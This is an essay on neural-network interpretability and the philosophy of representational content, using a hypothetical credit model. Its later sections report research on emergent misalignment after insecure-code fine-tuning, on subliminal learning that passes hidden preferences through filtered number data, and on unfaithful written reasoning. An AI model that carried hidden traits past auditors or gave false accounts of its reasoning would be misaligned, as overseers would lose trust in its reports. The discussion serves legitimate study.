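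Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the language model intact and making part of the autoencoder random. Their best baseline started with random directions and could adjust each one only slightly. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on a test of whether single features identify concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 and 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

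The near tie is less damning than it sounds, because "slightly" allowed each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough for a random direction to gain a substantial component of a learned one. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. On the concept test, however, even fixed random directions could equal an ordinary autoencoder, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

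They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test directly whether autoencoders would find them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Yet all four reproduced the activations fairly well, explaining about 71 percent of their variance.

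Even two runs of the same method can find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one run with its closest counterpart in the other. Only 30 percent of the features had a close match for Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for a much smaller model. Many of the unmatched features had clear descriptions, so they were not simply noise. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results.

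These runs differ in content because they produce different lists of what the layer represents, but the lists may not contradict each other. One run might have a feature for legal citations where another has separate features for courts and for dates, just as two maps can divide the same town into different districts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

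### Two teams and one kind of network

Five books on a shelf can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same result as doing a single one. Mathematicians call a collection like this, together with its rule for combining members, a group. Researchers have trained small neural networks to take two members of a group and output the result of combining them. Two teams studied these networks and reached different conclusions about the algorithm the networks use.

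Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks multiply matrices. One can assign a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The team found numbers from such matrices in the networks, both for the two inputs and for their result.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the networks sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that put the first book in third place. The networks then favour the answer that shares the most classes with the true result. The right answer shares five classes of this kind, one for each book, while a wrong answer shares at most three.

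Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In the main example, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, just as the rearrangements shuffle the books. How strongly a hidden unit responds to an input depends on where one of these points lands. This response can be calculated from the matrix's entries, as the first team observed, and is the same for every rearrangement that sends the point to the same place, as the second team observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a response pattern has both properties exactly when it has this structure.

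So the teams had described the same patterns in individual units in two ways, and did not really disagree about the content of those units. Neither had explained how the units combine. In the new account, a complete circuit has at least one unit for every pair of points, and the output adds up their contributions. This also explains why the networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another. The common set needs only five points, and so 25 units, while the other needs ten points and 100 units.

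Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program can always measure accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, but a good explanation should allow a shortcut. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, although they acknowledge that their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Their own explanation also failed for about half the networks, and closer inspection showed that many of these did not fit it.

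They also repeated the interventions that had seemed to support the coset explanation on a network where it could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. Passing an intervention test was therefore weak evidence for the explanation, though failing one might have been strong evidence against it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since analysed how two-layer networks learn patterns related to these matrices from a complete table of the group operation's results.

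### How researchers could respond

Preferring the simplest explanation, whether that means the smallest circuit or the plainest mapping, rules out enormous codebooks. But in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, it still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more unit. A simpler explanation can also omit the mechanism. "It multiplies the matrices" is a simpler account of the group networks than a sum over pairs of points, but it leaves out how the network does the multiplying.

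Testing on new inputs is a better defence against codebooks, because a codebook covers only the cases it lists. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it failed. Their theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample. But testing on new inputs doesn't always rule out wrong interpretations. XOR has only four inputs, and all the rival explanations fit every one of them. The parasite features also worked on held-out examples.

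A more demanding reply is to require several kinds of evidence at once, as Harding's criteria do. Removing dimensions showed that the carrying feature was false after interventions had seemed to confirm it, and attempted proofs revealed gaps in the explanations of the group networks. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also show that the parts of the network it leaves out make no causal difference.

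Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to match each claim to the evidence for it. For example, if changing a model's activations makes it refuse a request, this shows that the change causes refusal on the prompts tested, but not that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Researchers should therefore report which interventions they tried and which explanations those interventions could not distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A new kind of test may likewise distinguish explanations that earlier tests could not.

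Finally, researchers could accept that several explanations are good enough. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of two successful explanations is true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise starts from the fact that mappings are not unique, and compares networks using simplified versions of their workings.

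Whether Lucie could accept several explanations depends on how they differ. If two of them agree that SmartCredit treated her income as low and disagree only about which units recorded it, she can respond to both with a payslip. If one cites her income and the other her district, she needs to know which is right. Matched interventions can help determine this if the bank has enough applicants like the well-paid surgeon in a poor district, for whom the two explanations predict different scores.

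## What happens when training history and internal structure come apart?

When tests on SmartCredit can't rule out either of two explanations, the bank can also look at how the network got its weights. It might learn from the training records that the old assessors marked people down for low incomes and ignored districts. Training produces a network's internal structure, so its history and structure usually change together. The rival views are easiest to tell apart when either the history or the structure stays fixed and the other varies.

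### Same training, different internals

Networks trained on the same photographs can detect different properties, partly because training starts from random numbers. Cappelen and Dever warn that these properties could be very different. Perhaps the networks have given the same answers so far only because nobody has tested them on photographs for which their answers would differ.

Small, deliberate changes to an image can show what a network responds to. Drawing on research from 2014, Cappelen and Dever mention bits of coloured tape on an object, a slightly rotated camera angle, and a layer of pixel changes too faint to see. Such changes, called adversarial perturbations, can make a very accurate classifier fail most of the time, even though people recognise the same images easily.

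A simple detector shows how faint changes can have such a large effect. Suppose its input is a photograph of 100,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The detector multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and turns on a light if the total is above zero. A photograph of an empty road scores −300. Someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight by one step and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by one step. Each change adds only 0.01, but together they add 1,000, so the total rises to 700 and the light comes on. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 3, so ordinary testing can easily miss the weakness.

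Suppose tape on a stop sign keeps StopSignDetector's light off. Cappelen and Dever point out that calling this a misclassification assumes that the network was detecting stop signs. Perhaps it was detecting S, the complicated property of photographs that controls the light. In that case the tape removed S, and the network responded correctly.

The views differ on whether the network made a mistake. If labels determine content, it did, because the programmers labelled the photographs for stop signs. Millikan's version of teleosemantics implies the same, because turning on the light was useful only when there was a sign to stop for. On Neander's version, the network might represent S instead, because it responds to S. Egan would let a driver use one description and an engineer the other.

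Anyone who looks for content inside the network would need another experiment to check whether a middle layer still carries information about the sign when the tape is on, and whether repairing the later activations turns the light back on. If both were true, the network would have registered the sign and then lost it, which looks like a mistake even without the labels. If the information disappeared in the first layer, the internal evidence would give much less reason to describe the network's states in terms of stop signs.

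S is a poor candidate for what the light represents, because the light could never misrepresent it. It seems better to treat S as part of how the detector works. Two networks could then both represent stop signs but detect them by different properties, just as one birdwatcher identifies birds by song and another by plumage.

This reasoning has limits. Suppose every training photograph with a stop sign was taken in sunshine and all the others under cloud. A network could classify them all correctly by responding to sunlight. Sunlight would then be a shortcut, a feature that solves the training task without being what the task was about. The network would fail on any sunny street without a stop sign, and calling it an unreliable stop-sign detector would be as strained as calling the red light a bad giraffe detector. The label is much more plausible in the tape example, because the tape causes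 errors only in rare or contrived cases. But this is a difference of degree, and no theory so far specifies how unreliable a detector can be before the label stops applying.

Language models take shortcuts too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) collects examples, the first from GPT-3, a 2020 model. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers on all three tries, but each time it was given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it counted ten animals instead of nine. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for different objects. Six answers are weak evidence for this, and a single procedure that animal words disturbed would have failed in the same way. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but its correct answers do not show whether it had one procedure or had learned more cases.

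Looking inside a network gives better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that Othello-GPT worked out the board with a large collection of narrow rules. One rule marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's only when a player had just moved to A4 and there were discs on B4 and C4. This finding is about how the network worked out the board, which can be accurate even if the method was messy.

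### Same behaviour, different histories

Kumar and colleagues also compared networks that behaved practically the same on every possible input. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputting its colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Researchers can also plot each hidden unit's activation at every pixel to see what that unit contributes.

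The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the software altered the networks that generated them to make the next generation. People chose whatever looked interesting and usually had no final picture in mind. One line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from new random weights, to match the skull pixel by pixel using gradient descent. The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained network's units show irregular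 patches, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, changing one weight made the mouth taller or shorter and changing another made the skull wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense and nearly always broke its symmetry.

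The skull's ancestry helps explain the difference. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of its lineage, and a rough face with eyes and a mouth came before anything like a skull. Later pictures inherited these patterns. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished skull, and nothing in that process favored finding the symmetry first.

Kumar and colleagues say that the evolved network "knows" the skull is symmetric. More cautiously, we can say that it uses the same computation for both sides. For example, if an early unit squares the horizontal position, it outputs 9 for both 3 and −3, and any unit that depends only on its output will treat the two sides alike. This shared computation is part of the network's structure, and we can use it to predict what will happen when someone changes a weight. It is less clear whether it amounts to representing symmetry, because it is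 hard to say what the squaring unit would be getting wrong if the skull were lopsided.

The case is awkward for Dennett, who assigns beliefs by what best predicts behaviour. The two networks behave alike on every input, so he has no reason to interpret them differently. Someone who looks for content in internal structure would say that only one of them has a part for the mouth. Teleosemantics can support the same conclusion, because people kept pictures with recognisable mouths and so kept the weights that produced them. Networks that behave alike can therefore differ in internal structure, but comparing these two cannot show whether structure or history matters more for content, because they differ in both.

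It also has practical limits. Producing these pictures is a toy problem, far from what a language model does. Kumar and colleagues picked the published examples of weight changes to show both networks at their best, although they say the choices are broadly typical and have released the full set. They also considered whether the trained network might look orderly if its activations were combined differently, since income was hidden in p and q in the earlier example. Other ways of combining them, and changes to many weights at once, still gave disorderly results.

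Another difficulty is that the evolved network had very sparse wiring, which its software had built up from something small. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept much of this wiring, chose new random values for the other weights, and trained with gradient descent. Some hidden units became symmetric. In another experiment, they started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left it with much tidier units.

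Do and colleagues also measured tidiness. They changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score was the share of weights for which it did. When they compared networks with the same number of weights left, three standard ways of removing weights gave a score of zero, while their own method gave a score above zero. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers. Wiring and depth therefore explain at least part of what had looked like an effect of training history.

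People's open-ended choices are not essential either. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the skull comparison, trained a network to draw a Picbreeder butterfly while a second network learned to reconstruct its activations. They rewarded the first network for drawing accurately and for having activations that were easy to reconstruct. Its hidden units followed the butterfly's structure much better than those of an ordinarily trained network with nearly the same output. The method also helped a small transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. The transformer needed about a twelfth of the usual training steps to solve problems it had not seen.

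*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) used AI models instead of people to breed the networks. Changing weights in a skull network that the models bred altered the image fairly smoothly, and the results mostly still looked like skulls, but no single weight neatly opened a mouth or closed an eye.

Different histories can produce similar kinds of order, which creates a small puzzle for teleosemantics. A symmetric unit in Sheppard and colleagues' butterfly network may have survived because it helped draw the wings, because another network could easily reconstruct it, or both. Only the first reason concerns butterflies, and we could not tell from the unit's activations why it had survived.

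### Same internals, different history or use

Davidson's Swampman is an extreme example of someone with the same internal structure as an ordinary person but a different history. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a being who matches an ordinary person molecule for molecule. Landau and Keren explain why he is a problem for theories based on history. Neither evolution nor learning shaped his brain, so classical teleosemantics implies that his states represent nothing. Shea accepts this for Swampman's first moments, but adds that his states can acquire content as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results.

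A random number generator could in principle produce all 147,456 of SmartCredit's weights by chance. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, the chance of that is one in 2 to the power of 2,359,296. An internalist has to say the accidental network would represent exactly what SmartCredit does. According to teleosemantics, it would represent nothing at first. The view based on labels can't be applied, because no labels were used to produce the network.

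A bank would test a network with random weights before using it. If the accidental network matched the assessors on old cases and the bank put it into service, the tests and the new use would be good grounds for calling its output a credit score. They would be much weaker grounds for saying that the units in the middle represent anything, because keeping a whole network for its good scores does not give any single unit a function.

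Networks with identical internals are usually copies. Cappelen and Dever imagine that programmers in Oslo train a network to recognise photographs of ducks and email it to a computer in Austin. They ask whether the copy's states are also about ducks. It would be very inconvenient if they were not, because companies train a model once and run copies on many machines.

Unlike the accidental network, the Austin copy has its weights because of the duck photographs used in Oslo, even though the computer in Austin never processed one. If the programmers in Oslo had used photographs of geese, the copy's weights would have been different. Teleosemanticists can treat this as inheritance, much as a chick inherits a heart whose function was acquired by its ancestors' hearts. Internalists reach the same answer more easily, since the copy's weights match the original's.

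In another of Cappelen and Dever's cases, programmers have a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and want one that recognises eiders. They describe an eider's colouring, and another program uses the description to adjust the network's weights. The resulting network usually picks out eiders, although nobody has trained it on a photograph of one. A theory that requires labelled examples will have difficulty explaining how it could represent eiders. But on Kripke's account a description can introduce a name, and the description of the eider could fix the network's content in the same way. On teleosemantics, the network may not represent eiders until people keep it because it finds them. An internalist can also accept that the content is new, since the internals have changed, but that leaves unexplained why the content is *eider* and not some other bird with the same colours.

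A network's history can also continue after training. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories to patterns in new cases, until its classifications often differ from the original labels. It might have become more accurate than the doctors who labelled the cases, and now be correcting their mistakes. It might have moved to a more useful medical category, because what doctors call "cancer" groups together distinct conditions. Or it might have drifted to some combination of blood chemistry that is of no medical interest.

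If the output always means whatever the program currently tracks, even the useless version is never wrong. If it always means what the first labels meant, the version with the better medical category is wrong whenever it departs from the old one. Hospitals would probably want to call the useless version mistaken and give the improved one a new name. Cappelen and Dever point out that the same question arises about a researcher who keeps using the word "cancer" while her research drifts. They find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until speakers settle on one, which might take a hundred years.

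Their last example needs no change to the program. Lockdown is an imagined system that takes in data on weather, crime, disease and so on, and prints "safe" or "unsafe" for going outdoors. "Safe" means that Oslo is safe when Albert runs it in Oslo, and that Stockholm is safe when Beth runs it in Stockholm. The place is determined by the data and not by where the computer is, since Albert could enter Stockholm's data in Oslo before a trip.

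Normally the data would differ, and so would the activations. But suppose both cities happen to send the same figures while an unreported gas leak is spreading through Stockholm. Every activation is the same in the two runs, yet "safe" is true of Oslo and false of Stockholm. An internalist can reply that the network has the same general message both times, something like "the place these data came from is safe", and that the location determines which place that is. This reply works well for Lockdown, but if it were used everywhere, it would reduce the content of SmartCredit's states to something like "whatever usually causes this input is low", and Lucie could not learn from that description that the states were about her income.

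### Can content explain anything if the internals do the work?

The Oslo and Austin networks respond in the same way to the same photograph, whatever their states are about, because the photograph and the weights are enough to account for the response. So if content can change while the photograph, the weights and the response stay the same, it seems to play no part in producing the response. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that, similarly, the event that first gave a name its reference does not make a speaker walking down the street turn left instead of right.

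An externalist can reply that the next output is not the only thing to explain. A vending machine accepts a perfectly forged banknote as readily as a real one, so a note's being genuine does not explain what the machine does, though it does explain why the central bank printed the note. Similarly, the duck recogniser's weights explain why it responds to a particular photograph, and its training on ducks explains why it has those weights.

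Content can also help explain success. Suppose many of the "ducks" on a lake near Austin are plastic decoys. The network gives the same outputs as it would for real birds, so anyone using it to count ducks gets the wrong number. To explain why the network was useful in Oslo and misleading in Austin, we have to mention ducks and decoys as well as weights.

These are good answers, but they give content a different role from the one Lucie probably had in mind. "It took her income to be low" suggests that the content itself lowered her score. On the externalist account, an activation lowered it, and facts about past applicants make that activation a state about income. Lucie could still learn why the network has such a state and what document would show that it was wrong in her case. Internalists have the advantage if an explanation in terms of content must cite only what was at work when the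 network calculated her score of 550. But what was at work then may not be enough to make the state about income.

### What history predicts

A network's training history can be very useful for predicting its behavior, whether or not it determines what the network's internal states represent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on simple mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to answer in Spanish and in capitals, even when given very different kinds of prompts. The researchers then repeated the training with the same answers, but told the model before each example that it always speaks Spanish. When they tested this model without that instruction, it answered in English, often still in capitals. When they used a training instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in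 Spanish but not in capitals.

A likely explanation is that training changes a model only where its predictions are poor. Suppose a Spanish answer has a probability of 1 percent without the instruction and 99 percent with it. The instruction then lowers the penalty, on the log-loss measure used earlier, from 2 to about 0.004, which leaves little to correct. The Spanish no longer requires a general change in the model, but the capitals still do. Similarly, if every file from a harsh assessor at the bank carried the note "strict", SmartCredit might learn to be harsh only on files with that note.

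The same method also reduced a more worrying problem. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many other ways, including expressing hostile views about people. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removed it after training. The model still wrote insecure code but misbehaved far less in other ways. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention faulty code did not reduce the other misbehaviour, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

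Earlier training can determine what an instruction does. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, putting "You are Bob" before the Spanish answers worked much like telling the model directly that it speaks Spanish. A similar lesson about Alice and capitals had a weaker effect. Even with this method, some later prompts could still bring out unwanted behaviour. They tested only training on example answers, not training by reward.

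Subliminal learning, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, is a stranger effect of training history. In their main experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student began to name owls as its favourite animal. This largely worked only when the teacher and student had started as the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is expected, because a student can recover the preference from the numbers only if it shares the internal structures that turned the preference into those numbers.

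Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a shift in activations seems to pass from the teacher model to the student. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction, and fine-tuning the student on numbers the teacher wrote shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the teacher's shift while it was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Reversing the student's own shift removed more than half of the effect.

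More recent experiments show that a shared starting model helps greatly but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models that differed in known ways, such as their random starting weights or the order of their training text. They counted the students that came to favour the animal more than every comparison student trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

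| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Typical rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

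The effects in the lower rows are small but larger than chance would produce. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found the same pattern in bigger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats, another Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. After the same training, a Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

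Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared just as often, between 40 and 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of models and between 5 and 36 percent in another.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's weights while leaving the weights themselves unchanged. The preference passed most strongly when the addition was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. But Tang and colleagues did get it to pass in a small model by training all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one case, a student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction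 as the training, but in only 13 percent when the test had no opening instruction.

These experiments show that history helps people predict and find internal differences that the training data alone would not reveal. They don't show that history itself fixes content, because the models had different weights by the end, and anyone who could read the weights well enough could in principle find the difference there. Suppose two students had exactly the same weights, one from ordinary training and the other from a Swampman-like accident. If they then trained on the same numbers in the same order, with the same random choices, they would change identically. A network's past can affect its future behaviour only through what it has left in the network, so no experiment on behaviour could show that history adds something to content beyond the internals.

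Predictions of this kind may improve a great deal. Simon and colleagues point out that a network's architecture, data, task and learning rule can all be inspected, and they expect a theory that uses these to predict broad features of the network's hidden representations and final weights. Even with a very good theory of this kind, externalists and internalists could still disagree about what the predicted states represent.

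Subliminal learning is a problem for a simple version of teleosemantics. Fine-tuning strengthened the student's new direction because it helped predict numbers, and the preference for cats was a by-product. Judged by that stage alone, the direction's function is to predict numbers. But when Blank and colleagues added it to the original model's activations, that model also began to favour the animal. A supporter of teleosemantics can answer that pretraining on text about animals had already given the direction its role, and fine-tuning only strengthened it. This is plausible, because the original model responded to the direction without any training on the numbers. But it means that looking only at the latest stage of a network's history can give the wrong answer about a state's function.

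An auditor with only the fine-tuning data would find columns of numbers and no mention of animals. If the auditor also knew which model wrote the numbers and what its instructions were, they would know which preference to look for, and could tell from the student model's activations whether the student had acquired it.

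## Can outside facts settle what the intermediate states represent?

An auditor who knows a network's history has a good idea of what to look for inside it. Lucie wanted something similar when she asked what in her history had counted against her.

Facts outside the network help much more to settle what the output score represents than what the intermediate states that produce it represent. Labels and purposes apply directly to outputs, and can bear on intermediate states only through what those states contribute to the outputs.

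Cappelen and Dever admit that their theory leaves this gap. They regard the theory as a first step, because Lucie can't ask for a justification until there is a claim to justify.

### Giving reasons without looking inside

Cappelen and Dever then argue that the next step doesn't involve looking inside the network either. People have long explained and justified their decisions without knowing anything about the neural networks in their heads, so giving reasons doesn't require knowledge of internal structure. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant. If it is, Lucie could never learn why she was refused from a study of SmartCredit's weights.

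But knowledge we don't need can still be relevant. Someone can drive for years without knowing how an engine works and still benefit from a mechanic's knowledge when the car won't start. The inference from people to networks is even weaker, because people can give reasons, while SmartCredit only produces a number between 1 and 1,000. A loan officer can tell Lucie what concerns the application raised, and Lucie can ask further questions and compare the answers with how the officer treated other customers.

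The bank could supply reasons on SmartCredit's behalf, but they might be the wrong ones. Philosophers distinguish a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, which is the one someone acts on. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, even if the legislators passed it because they owned shares in bottled water companies. The bank could likewise write to Lucie that her late card payments justify a refusal. That might be true, and she might accept it, even though SmartCredit had not used the payments and had lowered her score because she followed fans of French film.

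Language models are more like the loan officer, since many write out their reasoning before they answer. But Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues suggesting that this written reasoning often gives a false account of why a model answered as it did.

We could find out whether Lucie's address counted against her by rerunning her application with a new address, without examining SmartCredit's internal states. The argument from human reason-giving is right to that extent. But SmartCredit might have used the address as a sign of low income, as a sign of falling house prices, or as a mark against her in itself. These are different reasons, and they differ in what the intermediate states represent.

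### From the task to the parts

Shea's theory, which Williams applies to language models, is the most developed attempt to connect outside facts with states inside a system. On this theory, a system's history fixes its task, though a designer's intentions can also do so. An internal state may be related to many things in the world, and the relation that determines its content is the one that directly explains how the state helps the system succeed at its task.

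For a network, this suggests a procedure:

1. Fix the task by finding out what training rewarded.
2. Find a state that affects the output.
3. List the things outside the network that the state varies with.
4. Intervene to weaken one of these links while leaving the others as they were, then repeat this for each link.
5. Compare how much each change harms the network's performance at its task.

The outside facts come in at the first and third steps, and the network's internals at the second and fourth.

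Suppose a simplified SmartCredit only accepts or refuses people, and refuses exactly those for whom one intermediate state is high. The state tends to be high for people with low incomes and for people with postcodes in poor districts. The bank tries SmartCredit on 1,000 old cases.

| Applicants | Number | State is high for |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, poor district | 400 | 400 |
| High income, poor district | 100 | 50 |
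| Low income, rich district | 100 | 50 |
| High income, rich district | 400 | 0 |

The state matches income in 900 cases and district in 900, so the correlations alone can't show which one it represents. The assessors retired long ago and left only their verdicts, which SmartCredit matches 90 percent of the time.

To weaken the link with income, the bank takes the state's values for everyone in the poor districts and deals them out again at random among the same 500 people. It does the same in the rich districts. The state is still high for 450 people in poor districts and 50 in rich ones, so it matches district as well as before. But within a district it no longer has anything to do with income, and its match with income falls to about 74 percent. To weaken the link with district instead, the bank shuffles the values within each income group. These are the invented results:

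| Change to the state | Agrees with the assessors | Right about who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Link with income weakened | 90% | 74% |
| Link with district weakened | 74% | 90% |

SmartCredit learned from the assessors' verdicts, so the relevant column is the middle one. Weakening the link with income doesn't lower the figure there, but weakening the link with district lowers it by 16 percentage points. On Shea's account, the state therefore represents living in a poor district. The assessors also seem to have been refusing people because of their addresses. If Lucie has a good salary but lives in a poor district, a high value is correct about her and a payslip won't help, so her complaint should be about the assessors' standards.

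Now suppose another bank trained a network on records of who repaid and happened to arrive at exactly the same weights. This network's task would be to predict repayment, so the right-hand column would count, and the state would represent low income. A high value for Lucie would then be a mistake, and her payslip would prove it. Here the network's task, an outside fact, settles what the state represents, which the weights and activations leave open. The task couldn't settle this alone, because another network with the same task might have relied on a state that tracked house prices.

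The example works well because the state sometimes follows income and sometimes district. If the state were high for everyone in a poor district and nobody else, shuffling its values within a district would change nothing, so the bank could not weaken the link with income while keeping the link with district. This is the hard case on which Neander's and Millikan's theories disagreed.

The bank might then try strengthening the link between the state and income. If the assessors had judged by income, editing the state to match everyone's income would raise agreement from 80 to 100 percent. But this would prove very little, because a state that tracked shoe size would also improve the verdicts if it controlled them and someone edited it to match the right answers. Weakening links that a state already has seems a fairer test.

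### Turning countries into capitals

Two early experiments on language models approximate parts of this procedure. The first concerns sensitivity to relations among internal states, which is one of Williams's two conditions for exploiting a structural correspondence.

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) worked mainly with GPT2-Medium, a small model even in 2023. They traced the list of numbers that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" to the MLP part of layer 19 by checking which word the model would produce if it stopped at each layer.

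They saved this list and used it in prompts that had nothing to do with capitals. One prompt repeated the words "table mug free China", a pattern the model normally continues with "China". When they replaced the outputs of several late MLP layers with the saved list, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

The results were weaker across their full set of 248 countries and territories. The right capital rose on average from about 10th place to about 3rd, and came first 21.3 percent of the time. The list had no real effect in about 37 percent of cases, and Merullo and colleagues suspect this is because the model only weakly associated some of the rarer countries with their capitals. Occasionally the model gave the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was also weaker in GPT-J, a larger model.

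Some of these failures may have occurred because activations also carry much other information. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) took Llama-2-7b's activations for "Athens", subtracted those for "Greece", added those for "China", and checked whether the result was closest to the activations for "Beijing". Such sums worked 47 percent of the time with the raw activations, and 80 percent of the time when the activations were first passed through the weights of the parts of the model that copy word meanings. The relation between countries and capitals is apparently more regular than the earlier failures suggested. However, Feucht and colleagues compared activations only with one another and did not test whether changing them would change the model's answers.

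Neither experiment shows which outside relation matters to what the states represent. Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but the word "Warsaw" also often appears near "Poland" in certain kinds of sentence. The saved list would work the same way whether the model relied on the political fact or on how writers use the words.

### Moving cities on an internal map

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations, and took their success as a sign that such models have some basic ingredients of a world model. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) objected in *More than Correlation* that this did not show whether a model uses the coordinates. They trained similar probes on two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and used the probes to work out how to change the activations for a city so that its predicted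 position moved.

In one test, a separate classifier predicted a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

Their other test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. They gave it a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", changed the activations for the city at layer 12 in 80 small steps, and let the later layers run. Pushing cities towards their true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while pushing them away cut it almost to zero.

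Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates helped little because the model was already doing nearly as well as it could. That is possible, but the damage from moving cities the other way might have little to do with geography. A city can get only so close to its true position, whereas 80 steps away from it may take the activations far from anything the model normally produces. Random changes had no effect in the classifier test, but Chen and colleagues don't report how such changes affect the model's own predictions.

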